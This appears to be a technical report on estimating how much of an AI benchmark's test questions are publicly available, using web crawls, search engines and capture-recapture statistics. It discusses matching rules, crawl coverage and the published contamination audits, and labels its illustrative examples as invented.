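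This policy also makes any estimate of the web's size from consecutive crawls unreliable. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives 77 billion pages for July and August 2022 (3.1 billion × 2.6 billion / 104 million). But a page fetched in July was less likely to be due for another visit in August, and this negative dependence biases the estimate upward. The crawler's preference for well-linked pages biases it downward, and the two counts alone can't show which effect is larger.

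A page of old exam questions hardly ever changes, so the crawler may fetch it once and then not return for many months. Its absence from one crawl is therefore weak evidence that it was not public. Suppose an auditor thinks a question has a 50% chance of being public, and that each crawl captures 4% of public questions. Not finding the question in one crawl lowers that probability to 49%, and not finding it in any of 12 independent crawls lowers it to 38%. Searching many real crawls is somewhat more informative than this, because the revisit policy makes them repeat fewer pages than independent crawls would.

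Common Crawl cuts off long files, as the search engine caches did, so it can miss a question that appears late in a file. The limit was one mebibyte (about a million characters of plain English) before March 2025 and is now five mebibytes.

### Dating a copy against a model's cutoff

A capture that contains a question and predates a model's data cutoff is the strongest evidence that the question was public in time to leak into the model. The earliest capture shows only that the question was public by that date, and it may have appeared earlier.

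A capture from after the cutoff is weaker evidence, because the question may be new or may be old text that the crawler had only just reached. *Dated Data* (2024) shows how common old text is in new crawls. It matched Wikipedia articles in RedPajama, an open training set, to dated versions of those articles. RedPajama includes a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but over 80% of RedPajama's Wikipedia documents were earlier versions, many of them from Common Crawl. A model trained on this data was best at predicting versions from mid-2019.

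The same result makes a stated cutoff less informative than it seems, because much of the training data may be years older than the cutoff. A question that appeared a month before the cutoff had far fewer chances to be crawled than one that had been online for five years.

This worked example uses an invented model with a data cutoff of 31 December 2025 and an invented chemistry question that an auditor finds on an exam site in December 2026. The captures are also invented, but the crawl dates are real and come from Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025), *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) and *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

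| Source | Date of the copy | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, 6–19 November 2025 | 12 November 2025 | The page, without the question |
| Common Crawl, 4–17 December 2025 | No copy | Nothing |
| Wayback Machine | 20 January 2026 | The page, with the question |
| Common Crawl, 6–19 February 2026 | 11 February 2026 | The page, with the question |
| Live web | December 2026 | The page, with the question |

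The exam site added the question between 12 November and 20 January. The cutoff falls inside that period, so these copies don't show whether the question was public in time. If every day in the period were equally likely, the chance that the site added it by 31 December would be 49 in 69, or 71%. The missing December copy does not lower this by much, since there may have been no reason for the crawler to return so soon. But it means this page cannot have entered the training data through the December crawl.

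The auditor then searches the text of the November crawl for the question itself, not just the exam site's address. The auditor finds a teacher's page, captured on 9 November 2025, with the question and its answer. The page is no longer on the live web, and no search engine lists it. But the capture shows that the question was public at least 52 days before the cutoff, regardless of when the exam site copied it.

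## Deciding whether a test question is in a crawl

The auditor in the chemistry example found the earliest copy of the question by searching the text of a crawl rather than looking up an address. A text search lets the auditor count questions, which a benchmark's public share is based on, whereas most of the coverage figures so far are based on pages. The two counts can differ because the same question may appear on dozens of pages and a single page may hold an entire benchmark.

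### Scattered and concentrated copies

In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) searched about 62 million web documents for items from nine benchmarks in order to remove them before training. They found 517 items in 243 documents. HellaSwag's 82 items came from 73 documents, or about one per document, while MMLU's 322 items came from only 117, or almost three per document. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was the most concentrated, with 34 items in nine documents.

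The share of a benchmark's questions found in a crawl varies more from crawl to crawl when most copies are on one page. The share is then high in any crawl that includes the page and close to zero in the others. If each question has its own page, chance differences in which pages are crawled average out over many pages, so similar crawls should hold similar shares of the benchmark.

### How Infini-gram mini searches a crawl

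Reading a whole crawl for every test question would take too long, so search tools build an index first. An index that can find any phrase is usually several times larger than the text, but the index of Infini-gram mini, which Xu and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, is only 44% as large. They used it on the Pile (an open training set from 2020), DCLM-baseline (a filtered selection from a decade of Common Crawl) and the seven Common Crawl crawls from January to July 2025.

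The index is an FM-index, which is common in genetics. It sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the text that follows it, and stores the character just before each position in that order. Positions followed by the same phrase end up next to each other, and the stored characters compress well because similar phrases tend to follow the same letters.

A search works backwards from the end of the query. Suppose the text is *banana* and the query is *ana*. The letter *a* occurs three times, and the characters before it are *b*, *n* and *n*, so *na* occurs twice. The character before each *na* is *a*, so *ana* also occurs twice. The number of steps depends on the length of the query, not the length of the text. Counting the occurrences of a 50-character string in the January crawl takes about a second. The tool can also reconstruct the text around a match, so an auditor can check whether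 it is the test question.

### The 50-character rule

Xu and colleagues don't search for a whole question at once. They take the 50-character substring that starts at each word of the question, and calculate the share of these substrings that appear anywhere in the corpus:

share found = substrings found at least once / all substrings

An item is dirty if the share is at least 80%, suspicious if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and clean if it is below 20%. For most benchmarks they search only for the question, because an answer may be a single number or word. For reading tests they search for the passage. They sample 1,000 items from any benchmark with more than that.

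The match must be exact, including capitalization, so one changed character breaks every substring that contains it. This makes the rule stricter for short questions than for long ones. If words average five letters, a 45-word question, about the length of a typical GSM8K problem, has 37 substrings. Changing one character near the middle breaks eight or nine of them, which leaves at most 78% and drops the item from dirty to suspicious. A 100-word passage has 92 substrings and stays dirty after two such changes.

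It is also more lenient than it looks because the substrings can come from different pages. An item can reach 80% even if no single page contains most of it.

### Six crawls in 2025

The public bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, lists the dirty rate of 24 benchmarks in the first six crawls. These are five of them:

| Benchmark | January | February | March | April | May | June |
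|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.5% | 9.0% | 12.1% | 11.5% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| GSM8K | 5.0% | 0.8% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 7.3% |
| MGSM | 5.6% | 1.6% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 72.8% | 6.0% |
| OpenbookQA | 14.6% | 30.2% | 13.2% | 13.4% | 13.2% | 12.2% |
| SQuAD | 2.7% | 33.0% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 8.5% |

MMLU stays between 9.0% and 13.5%, as expected for questions scattered across many exam and quiz sites. GSM8K rises in May to about a hundred times its April level, then falls back. OpenbookQA (school science questions) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) have smaller peaks in February.

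Some of these figures are wrong. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025), a dissertation by one of the tool's developers, gives the underlying counts. Based on these, GSM8K's January figure is 7.6%, not 5.0%, and SWE-bench has two dirty tasks in April, where the bulletin has none. The bulletin's MMLU figures from March onwards match Liu's counts of suspicious items, so they were probably copied from the wrong column. Liu's dirty rates for those months are 12.2%, 12.0%, 12.5% and 12.4%. MMLU therefore varied even less than the bulletin suggests, and the range of 9.0% to 13.5% still holds.

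### What probably caused the GSM8K spike

Xu and colleagues traced most of the January matches to a single dataset on Hugging Face. Its makers had added faulty solutions to GSM8K questions to test whether models could spot the errors. Xu and colleagues do not explain the jump in May.

MGSM consists of 250 GSM8K test questions and their translations into ten languages, and the bulletin's 250 items are presumably the English versions. In March, 89 of them were dirty. A random sample of 1,000 from GSM8K's 1,319 test questions would include about 67 of those 89, which is close to the 69 sampled questions that were dirty that month. Nearly all the GSM8K questions in the March crawl therefore seem to have been MGSM questions, and the simplest explanation is that the crawler fetched a page with part of MGSM on it.

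In May the two benchmarks had almost the same dirty rate, which suggests that the crawl contained a copy of the whole GSM8K test set. Liu's counts support this. There were 742 dirty questions and another 210 suspicious ones, so for 95% of the sample, at least a fifth of each question's text was in the crawl. A full copy with small changes to some questions would produce these numbers. Several partial copies could too, but they would all have had to enter the crawl in May and mostly drop out by June.

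A single dataset page could easily appear in one crawl and be missing from the next, because Common Crawl limits how many pages it collects from each host and so captures only a small sample of a site as large as Hugging Face.

### An audit that stopped in April

The first four crawls together held at most 13.4% of GSM8K, which is the sum of their rates and assumes that no question appeared in more than one crawl. With Liu's figure for January, the maximum is 16.0%. An auditor who searched all four and stopped in April would have reported that no more than about a sixth of the benchmark was in Common Crawl's recent data, but a month later the share was at least 74%.

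GSM8K's full test set has been public since 2021, so the public share had not changed and these dirty rates measure only the crawls' coverage. An auditor who finds a complete benchmark on one public page already knows the public share. The estimate is useful when the auditor has found only parts of the benchmark.

That estimate can't be calculated from the bulletin, which gives the rate for each crawl but doesn't list the items found. AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, had 12 dirty items in April and 12 in May. If they were the same 12, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would be 12 public problems. If only five were in both crawls, the estimate would be 29. To find the overlap, an auditor would have to repeat the searches and record which items each crawl contains. This is feasible because Xu and colleagues offer a public API for querying the index.

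### Counting pages instead of questions

A crawl captures all the questions on a page together, except any past the point where it cuts off a long file. Ten questions from one page therefore provide little more information about the crawl's coverage than one would. No published study seems to have worked out how this affects estimates of a benchmark's public share, but the calculation is straightforward.

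Suppose that each question is on one page, that page *i* has *s*ᵢ questions, and that a crawl captures pages independently with the same probability. The variance of the number of questions captured is then larger than it would be with one question per page, by a factor of

(sum of *s*ᵢ²) / (sum of *s*ᵢ)

If every page has ten questions, the factor is 10 and the standard deviation is about three times as large. If 200 questions share one page and another 200 each have their own page, the factor is 100.5 and the standard deviation is about ten times as large. The average number of questions per page in the second case is only about two, so using it would understate the factor.

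MMLU shows the effect on a small scale. Liu counted an average of 119 dirty questions per crawl in a sample of 1,000. If each page held one question, the standard deviation of that count would be about 10, and February's count of 90 would be surprisingly low. But Gowtham and colleagues found an average of nearly three questions per page, which raises the standard deviation to at least 17, so chance could easily explain February's count.

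The same correction applies to the overlap between two sources. Suppose 400 public questions are on 40 pages, ten on each, and two independent sources each hold half of the pages. On average they share ten pages, or 100 questions.

| Unit of counting | In each source | In both | Chapman's estimate, in questions | Two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 100 | 399 | 39 |
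| Pages | 20 | 10 | 391 | 110 |

The estimates are similar, but the realistic margin of error is nearly three times as wide. Sharing pages does not bias the estimate in this example, because the sources capture pages independently and every page has the same chance of capture.

In real benchmarks, the same question can be on a large page and several small ones. An auditor can then put questions that share a page into one group, draw groups at random with replacement and recompute the estimate, repeat both steps a thousand times, and report the range that contains 95% of the results. This method, called a cluster bootstrap, works poorly if a few groups hold most of the questions. To check for that, the auditor can remove the largest page from every source and see how much the estimate changes.

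Some benchmarks also group their questions. SQuAD has several questions about each passage, and Xu and colleagues search for the passage, so one captured passage can make several questions dirty.

### Partial matches

The HellaSwag results show a weakness of the 80% threshold. Of 1,000 sampled HellaSwag items, none were dirty in DCLM-baseline, but 341 were suspicious. Reporting only the dirty rate would have put HellaSwag at 0%, although Li and colleagues found 12.4% of it with a different rule.

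The items' format is the likely cause. Many come from WikiHow articles, but HellaSwag adds bracketed labels for headings and steps and changes some capital letters. Any 50-character substring that includes a label or a changed letter fails to match the original article. The remaining text can still produce enough matches to make an item suspicious. In that case the article is in the corpus, but the item as HellaSwag presents it may not be.

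Whether such an item has leaked depends on the task. In a HellaSwag item, the model must pick the sentence that continues a passage, and for the WikiHow items the right choice is the article's own next sentence. A model trained on the article has therefore had the answer in its training data, even without the benchmark's labels.

In other benchmarks, a suspicious match can be much weaker evidence that a question is in the crawl. In BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, between 29% and 40% of the sampled items were suspicious in each of the six crawls, but at most 3.2% were dirty. Many of its tasks begin every question with the same sentences, so a page that quotes one example can partially match all the questions of that type, even if it contains nothing specific to the others.

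Reading a random sample of each benchmark's suspicious items is better than treating them all as found or all as missing, since the cause is usually the same throughout a benchmark. If reading is impractical, an auditor can calculate the estimate twice, with and without the suspicious items.

### Questions without answers, and accidental matches

Xu and colleagues also checked what the dirty matches contained. For each dirty item, they took its rarest 50-character substring, retrieved the text around one match, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to classify that text.

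| What the matching text contained | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and its answer, as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| The question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| The question without the correct answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

The columns add up to slightly less than 100%, and Xu and colleagues do not explain the rest.

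The share of items without answers is highest in the January crawl, and the dataset of faulty GSM8K solutions may largely explain this. GSM8K accounts for 76 of the 676 dirty items that Liu counts in that crawl. If all 76 came from that dataset, they would make up more than a third of the items without answers.

The true share without answers is probably lower than the table suggests. GPT-4o mini received only 400 characters on either side of the match, so it would have missed an answer key at the bottom of a page, where exam sites often put one. It also received only one copy of each question, and another page might have had the answer. To find how many questions are public *with* their answers, an auditor should check every matching page for the answer, then make a separate estimate that counts, in each source, only the pages that include it.

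Unrelated matches mostly involve short questions. For example, the CommonsenseQA question "Where do you buy vegetables?" also appeared in dialogue unrelated to the benchmark. The question is only 28 characters long, too short to contain a 50-character substring, so the search had very little text to match. Including the answer options in the search would remove almost all of these matches, because an unrelated page is very unlikely to list the same five options. But it would also miss real copies that omit or reorder the options.

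### Small edits and changed numbers

Exact search can't find a question that someone has reworded. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) describes a tool that can find some of these. It represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and accepts a phrase if its words are close enough to those of the query. It also allows extra or missing words, and penalizes words like "the" less than informative ones. The number of similar phrases would grow rapidly with the length of the query, so the tool builds them one word at a time and discards any beginning that never occurs in the corpus.

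They tested 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks against FineWeb-Edu, a training set of 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They split each question into ten-token sequences and used the same 80% threshold as Xu and colleagues. Exact search flagged 338 questions, or 13.2%. The softer search flagged another 36, and the researchers read all of them:

- 18 were the same question with slight changes, such as an added comma.
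- 11 were the same problem with different numbers.
- 7 were false matches.

One of the 18 was an MMLU question about direct and alternating current. The benchmark has "dc" and "ac" in lower case, but the web page has them in capitals. That difference alone would stop many of Infini-gram mini's substrings from matching.

The 11 questions with different numbers need separate treatment. For example, one problem in the MATH benchmark asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. The corpus has the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by a solution. A model could learn the method from that page, which could affect its score. But the page doesn't contain the benchmark item itself, and teachers have probably set the same exercise with many different numbers, so an auditor counting public items should leave this one out.

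That leaves 18 additional copies. If all 338 exact matches were correct, which the researchers did not check, exact search missed 18 of 356 copies, or about 5%. This is a minimum because the softer search can also miss copies. It compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", and it still requires most of the words to be in the same order.

### Paraphrases and translations

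The 5% figure also leaves out thorough paraphrases, which seem to be far more common. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for them in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They used one language model to find passages similar in meaning to each benchmark item, and a second to check whether each passage posed the same task, posed a more general one, or supplied the key idea. They found at least one such passage for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming contest site Codeforces.

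Standard text-matching rules caught few of the pairs already found. A rule from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which looks for shared 50-character substrings, caught 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the rules together caught 10.9% and 0.6%.

These numbers don't mean that exact search misses more than 90% of public copies. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Programmers have written that function many times, and the matching passage in the training data is ordinary code that shares almost no wording with the exercise. Spiesberger and colleagues are studying what helps a model solve a problem, and their broad definition suits that purpose. In their experiments, training on reworded versions of some items raised benchmark scores. But the definition is too broad for estimating how many items are public, because nearly every simple exercise would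 count whether or not anyone had copied the benchmark.

Translation is a clearer case, since a translated question is still the same question. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search of all the models' training data for eight-token sequences shared with 208 benchmarks, and acknowledges that this search will not find translated or paraphrased items. MGSM alone puts 250 GSM8K questions on the web in ten other languages.

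Machine translation could make such copies much more common. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents a training set of text translated into 36 languages. Its makers did not remove benchmark items before releasing it, so any English test question in the original text could appear in dozens of translations. An auditor can search for translations of the questions, but a sentence can be translated in many ways, so exact matches will be rare.

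### How matching errors change the estimate

How a matching error changes the two-source estimate depends on whether the error affects one source or both. The next table adds different errors to the earlier example, in which 400 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are public.

| Error | Found in A | Found in B | Found in both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 200 | 150 | 400 |
| The same 30 private items match unrelated text in both | 330 | 230 | 180 | 422 |
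| 30 private items match unrelated text in A, and 30 others in B | 330 | 230 | 150 | 506 |
| A tenth of the public items have only reworded copies | 270 | 180 | 135 | 360 |
| Half the public items are short, and each search misses half of their copies | 225 | 150 | 94 | 360 |

False matches distort the estimate most when they affect different items in the two sources, because they raise both totals without adding to the overlap. If a share *f* of the matches in each source is false and none of the false matches coincide, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 / (1 − *f*)². At the 3% that Xu and colleagues report for the January crawl, the estimate would be about 6% too high. A common phrase like the one about vegetables is likely to appear in both sources, so the actual error would be smaller.

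Random misses cancel out, but misses caused by rewording don't, because a reworded page has the same wording in both sources and exact search will miss it in both. If exact search misses 5% of public items this way, an estimate of 400 should be about 421.

In the last row of the table, the searches miss copies independently but miss more copies of short questions than of long ones. This resembles the problem of prominent and obscure pages, but is easier to correct because the auditor knows how long each question is. Estimating short and long questions separately gives 200 of each, which adds up to the correct total of 400.

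With lightly edited English text, then, matching errors are likely to change the estimate by a few per cent, much less than dependence between the sources can. They can have a larger effect when the overlap is small. In the earlier example with 40 items in each source, an overlap of five gave an estimate of 279. If the search of B misses one of the five, the estimate rises to 327. An auditor with so few shared items should search again for each item found in only one source, using a looser rule to search the other source and reading the results.

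## Combining a search engine with a crawl index

No published audit seems to have searched two copies of the web separately for every question in a benchmark. The closest is the 2023 audit by Li and colleagues, which used both Bing and Common Crawl. It shows that the combination works on thousands of questions, but a design choice makes it impossible to estimate how many public questions both sources missed.

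### From a question to a matched page

Li and colleagues put each question through four steps:

1. They turned the question and its correct answer into one statement. If the question had a blank, they put the answer there, and otherwise they added it at the end. They left out the wrong options.
2. They searched for the statement with Bing's API, a service that lets a program run searches. They limited the results to the years when a model's developers were collecting training data, such as 2017 to 2020 for Meta's Llama models.
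3. They compared the statement with the text of the pages Bing returned, and counted a page as a match if its METEOR recall was above 0.75.
4. They looked up the address of each matching page in Common Crawl's index.

METEOR is a score from machine translation research. Its recall is roughly the share of one text's words that also appear in another, counting different forms of the same word as matches. Li and colleagues chose it because exact matching had missed too many real copies. To avoid accidental matches, they lowered the score when the words came in a different order and compared each statement only with passages up to twice its length.

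Because the statement includes the answer, the rule can miss pages that have only the question. The statement about Anderson's ACT theory, quoted earlier, has 11 words from the question and 7 from the answer. A page with only the question contains 61% of those words, which is too few to count as a match. This is probably part of the reason 83% of the matched MMLU questions appeared with their answers.

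The fourth step saved a great deal of work, because the address lookups needed only 2.5 terabytes of data in total, while Common Crawl was producing about 20 terabytes a month. But a lookup can give a false positive if Common Crawl copied the page before the question was on it. It can also miss a question that Common Crawl holds at an address Bing did not return.

### Results for six benchmarks

The results cover October 2020 to October 2023. The last column is a new calculation from the published counts. ARC is a set of school science questions.

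| Benchmark | Items | Found by Bing | Page also in Common Crawl | Share of all items | Share of Bing's finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 1,346 | 618 | 616 | 45.8% | 99.7% |
| MMLU | 13,987 | 4,285 | 4,077 | 29.1% | 95% |
| ARC | 1,172 | 372 | 336 | 28.7% | 90% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1,690 | 1,247 | 12.4% | 74% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 44 | 20 | 1.6% | 45% |
| Winogrande | 1,267 | 54 | 14 | 1.1% | 26% |

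The three benchmarks built from exams have the highest shares, which Li and colleagues attribute to how widely people share and discuss exam questions. These shares also grew the most, by up to 21 percentage points since the 2017–2020 period, while CommonsenseQA and Winogrande rose by 0.3 points or less. The change for HellaSwag is unclear because Li and colleagues report both an increase of 8.3 points, which implies an earlier share of 4.1%, and an earlier share of 8.3%.

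Some of the growth may come from pages disappearing. Li and colleagues apparently ran the searches for both periods in 2023, when Bing could no longer return pages from 2017 to 2020 that had since gone offline. Missing pages are unlikely to explain all of the growth. Even if 38% of the early pages had vanished, the loss the Pew Research Center found over a whole decade, MMLU's earlier share of 8.7% would rise only to about 14%, half the later figure.

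The last column estimates Common Crawl's coverage of the questions that Bing could find. For the exam benchmarks, coverage is at least 90%, far more than a single crawl would be expected to hold. The lookup covered three years of crawls, and a question with several copies had several chances to be in one of them.

The figures for CommonsenseQA and Winogrande come from only 44 and 54 questions. Given sampling error, the true values could be about 32% to 60% for CommonsenseQA and 16% to 39% for Winogrande, so the two may not differ, but both are lower than HellaSwag's. This is likely because people rarely post these questions on quiz sites. Most public copies are probably on large dataset hosts and code repositories, which Common Crawl samples only lightly. False matches in Bing's results could also lower the figures.

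### The count that is missing

Li and colleagues looked in Common Crawl only for pages that Bing had already found, so their method cannot reveal a question that Bing missed. Looking up search results in the Wayback Machine has the same limitation.

For MMLU, using the 4,077 matches as Common Crawl's total gives a Lincoln-Petersen estimate of 4,285, exactly the number that Bing found.

If *x* is the number of questions that only Common Crawl held, the estimate is

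4,285 × (4,077 + *x*) / 4,077

If *x* were 1,000, about 5,336 questions would be public, or 38% of MMLU instead of the 31% that Bing found. The published counts are consistent with any value of *x* from zero to several thousand.

### Searching each source for every question

To fix this, an auditor has to search the text of the crawl for every question, including those the search engine missed. Li and colleagues suggested searching the full text of Common Crawl as future work but expected it to cost more. The index Xu and colleagues built has since made such searches fast for the crawls it covers.

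The two searches should use the same matching rule and cover roughly the same dates. If the auditor accepts loose matches from the search engine but only exact ones from the crawl, reworded copies will seem to be missing from the crawl.

A text search would also find copies at other addresses, which may include some of the 40 Winogrande questions that Bing found but the address lookup did not.

A random sample of questions is enough to estimate a benchmark's public share, which can keep the cost low. Li and colleagues paid about $15 per 1,000 Bing searches and spent about $900 in total, enough for roughly two searches for each of their 29,035 questions. At that price, searching for 1,000 questions both with and without their answers would cost about $30.

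The estimate would still need the allowance for dependence described earlier.

### Agreement with Llama 2's own figures

Li and colleagues could check their method against Llama 2, because Meta had searched the model's real training data for two of the six benchmarks. For HellaSwag, Meta found 8.4% of the questions and Li and colleagues found 8.3%. For MMLU, the figures were 11% and 8.7%. (The version that Li and colleagues published in 2024 gives 9.7% instead of 8.7%.)

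This is encouraging for a method that doesn't examine the training data, but the MMLU comparison depends on the definition of contamination. Meta's 11% counts questions with more than 80% of their text in the training data, and a broader definition gave over 16%. Similar totals also don't show that the two searches found the same questions. Two unrelated selections of 8.4% and 8.3% of HellaSwag would each contain more than 800 questions but share only about 70.

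Li and colleagues also compared the effect on scores. Meta reported that its largest Llama 2 model scored 7.4 points higher on leaked HellaSwag questions than on the rest, and Li and colleagues found a gap of 7.3 points for questions that appeared with their answers. The accuracies they report for the Llama base models on those questions are all multiples of 1/110, so they probably tested only 110 such questions. With so few, chance could move the gap by about seven points either way, so the close match with Meta's figure could be a coincidence.

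On the humanities part of MMLU, Meta's gap was 9.8 points, which the 2023 paper compares with a gap of 8.5 points. The 8.5-point gap matches the paper's results for questions found *without* their answers. For questions found with their answers, the gap was 13.5 points.

### Leaked questions or easier questions?

A gap between matched and unmatched questions is not necessarily an effect of leakage, because the matched questions may have been easier or harder to begin with. Suppose that a model with no leaked questions would answer a fraction *p*₁ of the matched questions correctly and *p*₀ of the unmatched ones. If a share *t* of the matched questions was in its training data, and it answers a fraction *q* of those correctly, then

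gap = *t*(*q* − *p*₁) + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

The first term is the effect of leakage and the second is the difference in difficulty. Testing one model on the two groups gives only their sum.

The MMLU results show that the second term can be large. On questions that were online without their answers, 14 of the 15 models that Li and colleagues tested scored 9 to 15 points lower than on unmatched questions. Seeing a question during training is unlikely to make a model that much worse at answering it. Li and colleagues suggest that no one had posted answers to these questions because they were too hard.

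Nine models scored higher on MMLU questions that appeared with their answers than on unmatched questions, and six scored lower, never by more than three points. Leakage may have raised scores by more than the difference in scores if the matched questions were harder than average, or may have had no effect if they were easier.

The evidence from C-Eval is better because some models can serve as a control. The 14-point gap is for one model, Yi 6B, on questions that appeared with their answers. Two other models trained on a lot of Chinese text, Qwen 7B and Baichuan2 7B, had gaps of 6.7 and 3.8 points. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which were trained mainly on English, had gaps of 2.3 and −1.1 points. If the matched questions were just easier, those two models should have done better on them too.

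The control isn't perfect. Llama 2 7B answered only about 31% of the unmatched questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so easier questions would hardly raise its score. Mistral's 47% leaves more room to show a difference. With more than 500 questions in each group, Yi's gap is also far too large to be due to chance. Leakage is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the gap, although the matched questions could have been easier only for models that know Chinese well.

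### Later audits

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) adapted the search step for a tool that looks for flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks. The tool searches the web for the question and its answer, then uses a language model to check whether the results contain the item. It does not search Common Crawl. They tested up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks and found 45% of the MMLU questions online, 38% of those from ARC, 6% from CommonsenseQA and almost none from HellaSwag.

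Bing searches had found 17% of HellaSwag in 2023. The difference is probably due to the definitions, because Balepur and colleagues do not count a page that has the relevant information but not the question itself. Under Li and colleagues' rule, a WikiHow article can match the text of a HellaSwag item without being a copy of it. MMLU's increase from 31% to 45% is equally hard to interpret, since the search engine and the matching rule both changed.

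For capture-recapture, the most useful result from Balepur and colleagues is their measurement of how much a search API misses. People searched by hand for 229 questions in Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Brave, and found about 54% of them. The best automatic combination, Google's API with OpenAI's GPT-5, was right about 86% of the questions it flagged. But judging by its published scores, it flagged only about 56% of the questions that people had found. Balepur and colleagues say that Google's API returned only some of the results available on its public search page.

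The same scores imply that about 37% of the questions the tool did not flag were online. If these error rates applied to MMLU, its public share would be about 59% (86% of the 45% flagged, plus 37% of the rest). This estimate is rough because the rates combine 12 benchmarks and may be quite different for MMLU alone. The correction doesn't require two sources to be independent, but it assumes that people can find the questions the API missed. If they miss some too, the estimate is still too low.

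Balepur and colleagues also compared the scores of ten models on flagged and unflagged questions. On MMLU, the models averaged 85% on flagged questions and 75% on unflagged ones. They conclude that leaked questions tend to raise accuracy, but the models scored lower on flagged questions in eight of the 12 benchmarks, and two of the other four had hardly any flagged questions. They repeated the analysis with a statistical measure of difficulty and found that flagged questions were easier on average. This analysis can't separate leakage from difficulty, because they calculated the measure from the same models' answers. Removing the flagged questions left the ranking of the ten models unchanged.

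*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (October 2026) describes a smaller audit that is a good example of how to keep records. The auditors searched for 20 tasks from a short version of SWE-bench. They fixed two queries for each task in advance: its ID and a distinctive ten-token sequence from its description. They ran all 40 queries with OpenAI's web search on 25 August 2026 and examined the top ten results. They treated each hit only as a lead until one of them had checked the original page. They kept the queries and evidence because results change with the date and the search service.

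### Which search services are left

Nobody can repeat the 2023 audit exactly, because Microsoft shut down the Bing Search APIs on 11 August 2025. PPC Land (2025) reports that the shutdown, announced three months earlier, applied to every price tier, and that the suggested replacement costs 40% to 483% more. Large customers such as DuckDuckGo reportedly kept their access, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs*.

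The replacement, Grounding with Bing Search, gives search results to an AI agent. Dubois explains in *Microsoft Retires Bing Search APIs Today* that the service returns Bing's data as part of a chatbot's response. This works poorly for an auditor because the chatbot may leave out pages the auditor needs to check.

Google's API is also about to close. It no longer accepts new customers and will end for existing ones on 1 January 2027, according to Google's *Custom Search JSON API* page. Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* says that new custom search engines can cover only sites chosen in advance, and that anyone who needs the whole web must contact the company. heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* puts the limit at 50 domains and reports that whole-web search has no public price. An engine limited to 50 domains could still search the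 main dataset hosts and quiz sites, but it would miss copies elsewhere.

Several smaller companies also sell search results. In Balepur and colleagues' test, Serper agreed with people on 68% of the questions, close to the 71% for Google's API. Perplexity agreed on 64%, Exa on 59%, Tavily on 58% and Brave on 54%. Brave did no better than a rule that marks every question as online. Serper resells Google's results, so the two should count as one source.

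For a small audit, searching by hand may be the best option. Suppose an auditor searches for 200 randomly chosen questions by hand and then searches a crawl for the same questions. If 40% of the benchmark is public, and the hand search finds 75% of the public questions while the crawl search finds 50%, the estimate would typically be within about nine percentage points of the true share. This margin doesn't account for dependence between the two searches.

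## From a public copy to training data

Even a precise estimate of how much of a benchmark is public doesn't establish how many of those items a particular model trained on. Most web pages are never included in a training set, and some test questions get into training data without passing through a web crawl.

### A chain of probabilities

To enter the training data through an open crawl, a public item has to get through three steps:

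1. A crawl captures it before the model's data cutoff. The probability of this is *a*.
2. The developer's filters keep it. Among captured items, the probability of this is *b*.
3. Decontamination, which removes text that matches benchmark items, misses it. Among the items that the filters keep, the probability of this is *d*.

The probability of all three is *a* × *b* × *d*. An item can also arrive by a route that doesn't involve an open crawl. If this happens with probability *r*, independently of the crawl, the share of public items in the training data is

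1 − (1 − *a* × *b* × *d*) × (1 − *r*)

The next table applies this to the earlier invented benchmark, where 400 of the 1,000 items are public. The probabilities are also invented. In the first row, *a* is 80%, *b* is 30%, *d* is 50% and *r* is 10%, and each later row changes one of them.

| Change | Share arriving through the crawl | Share arriving by any route | Public items in the training data |
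|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 20.8% | 83 |
| Crawls capture 40% | 6% | 15.4% | 62 |
| Filters keep 2% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 43 |
| Filters keep 90% | 36% | 42.4% | 170 |
| Decontamination misses 5% | 1.2% | 11.1% | 44 |
| No decontamination | 24% | 31.6% | 126 |
| No other routes | 12% | 12% | 48 |
| Other routes supply 50% | 12% | 56% | 224 |

A single low probability is enough to keep most items from reaching the training data through the crawl, but it doesn't affect the other routes. If the other routes supply half of the public items, perfect decontamination of the crawl lowers the count only from 224 to 200.

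The crawl and the other routes are probably not independent, since a well-known benchmark is more likely to reach the training data by both. With the starting values, the total could range from 48 items, if everything that came by another route was also in the crawl data, to 88, if there was no overlap.

The probabilities apply to items, and an item reaches the training data if any copy of it does. If each copy independently had a 12% chance, an item with five copies would have a 47% chance.

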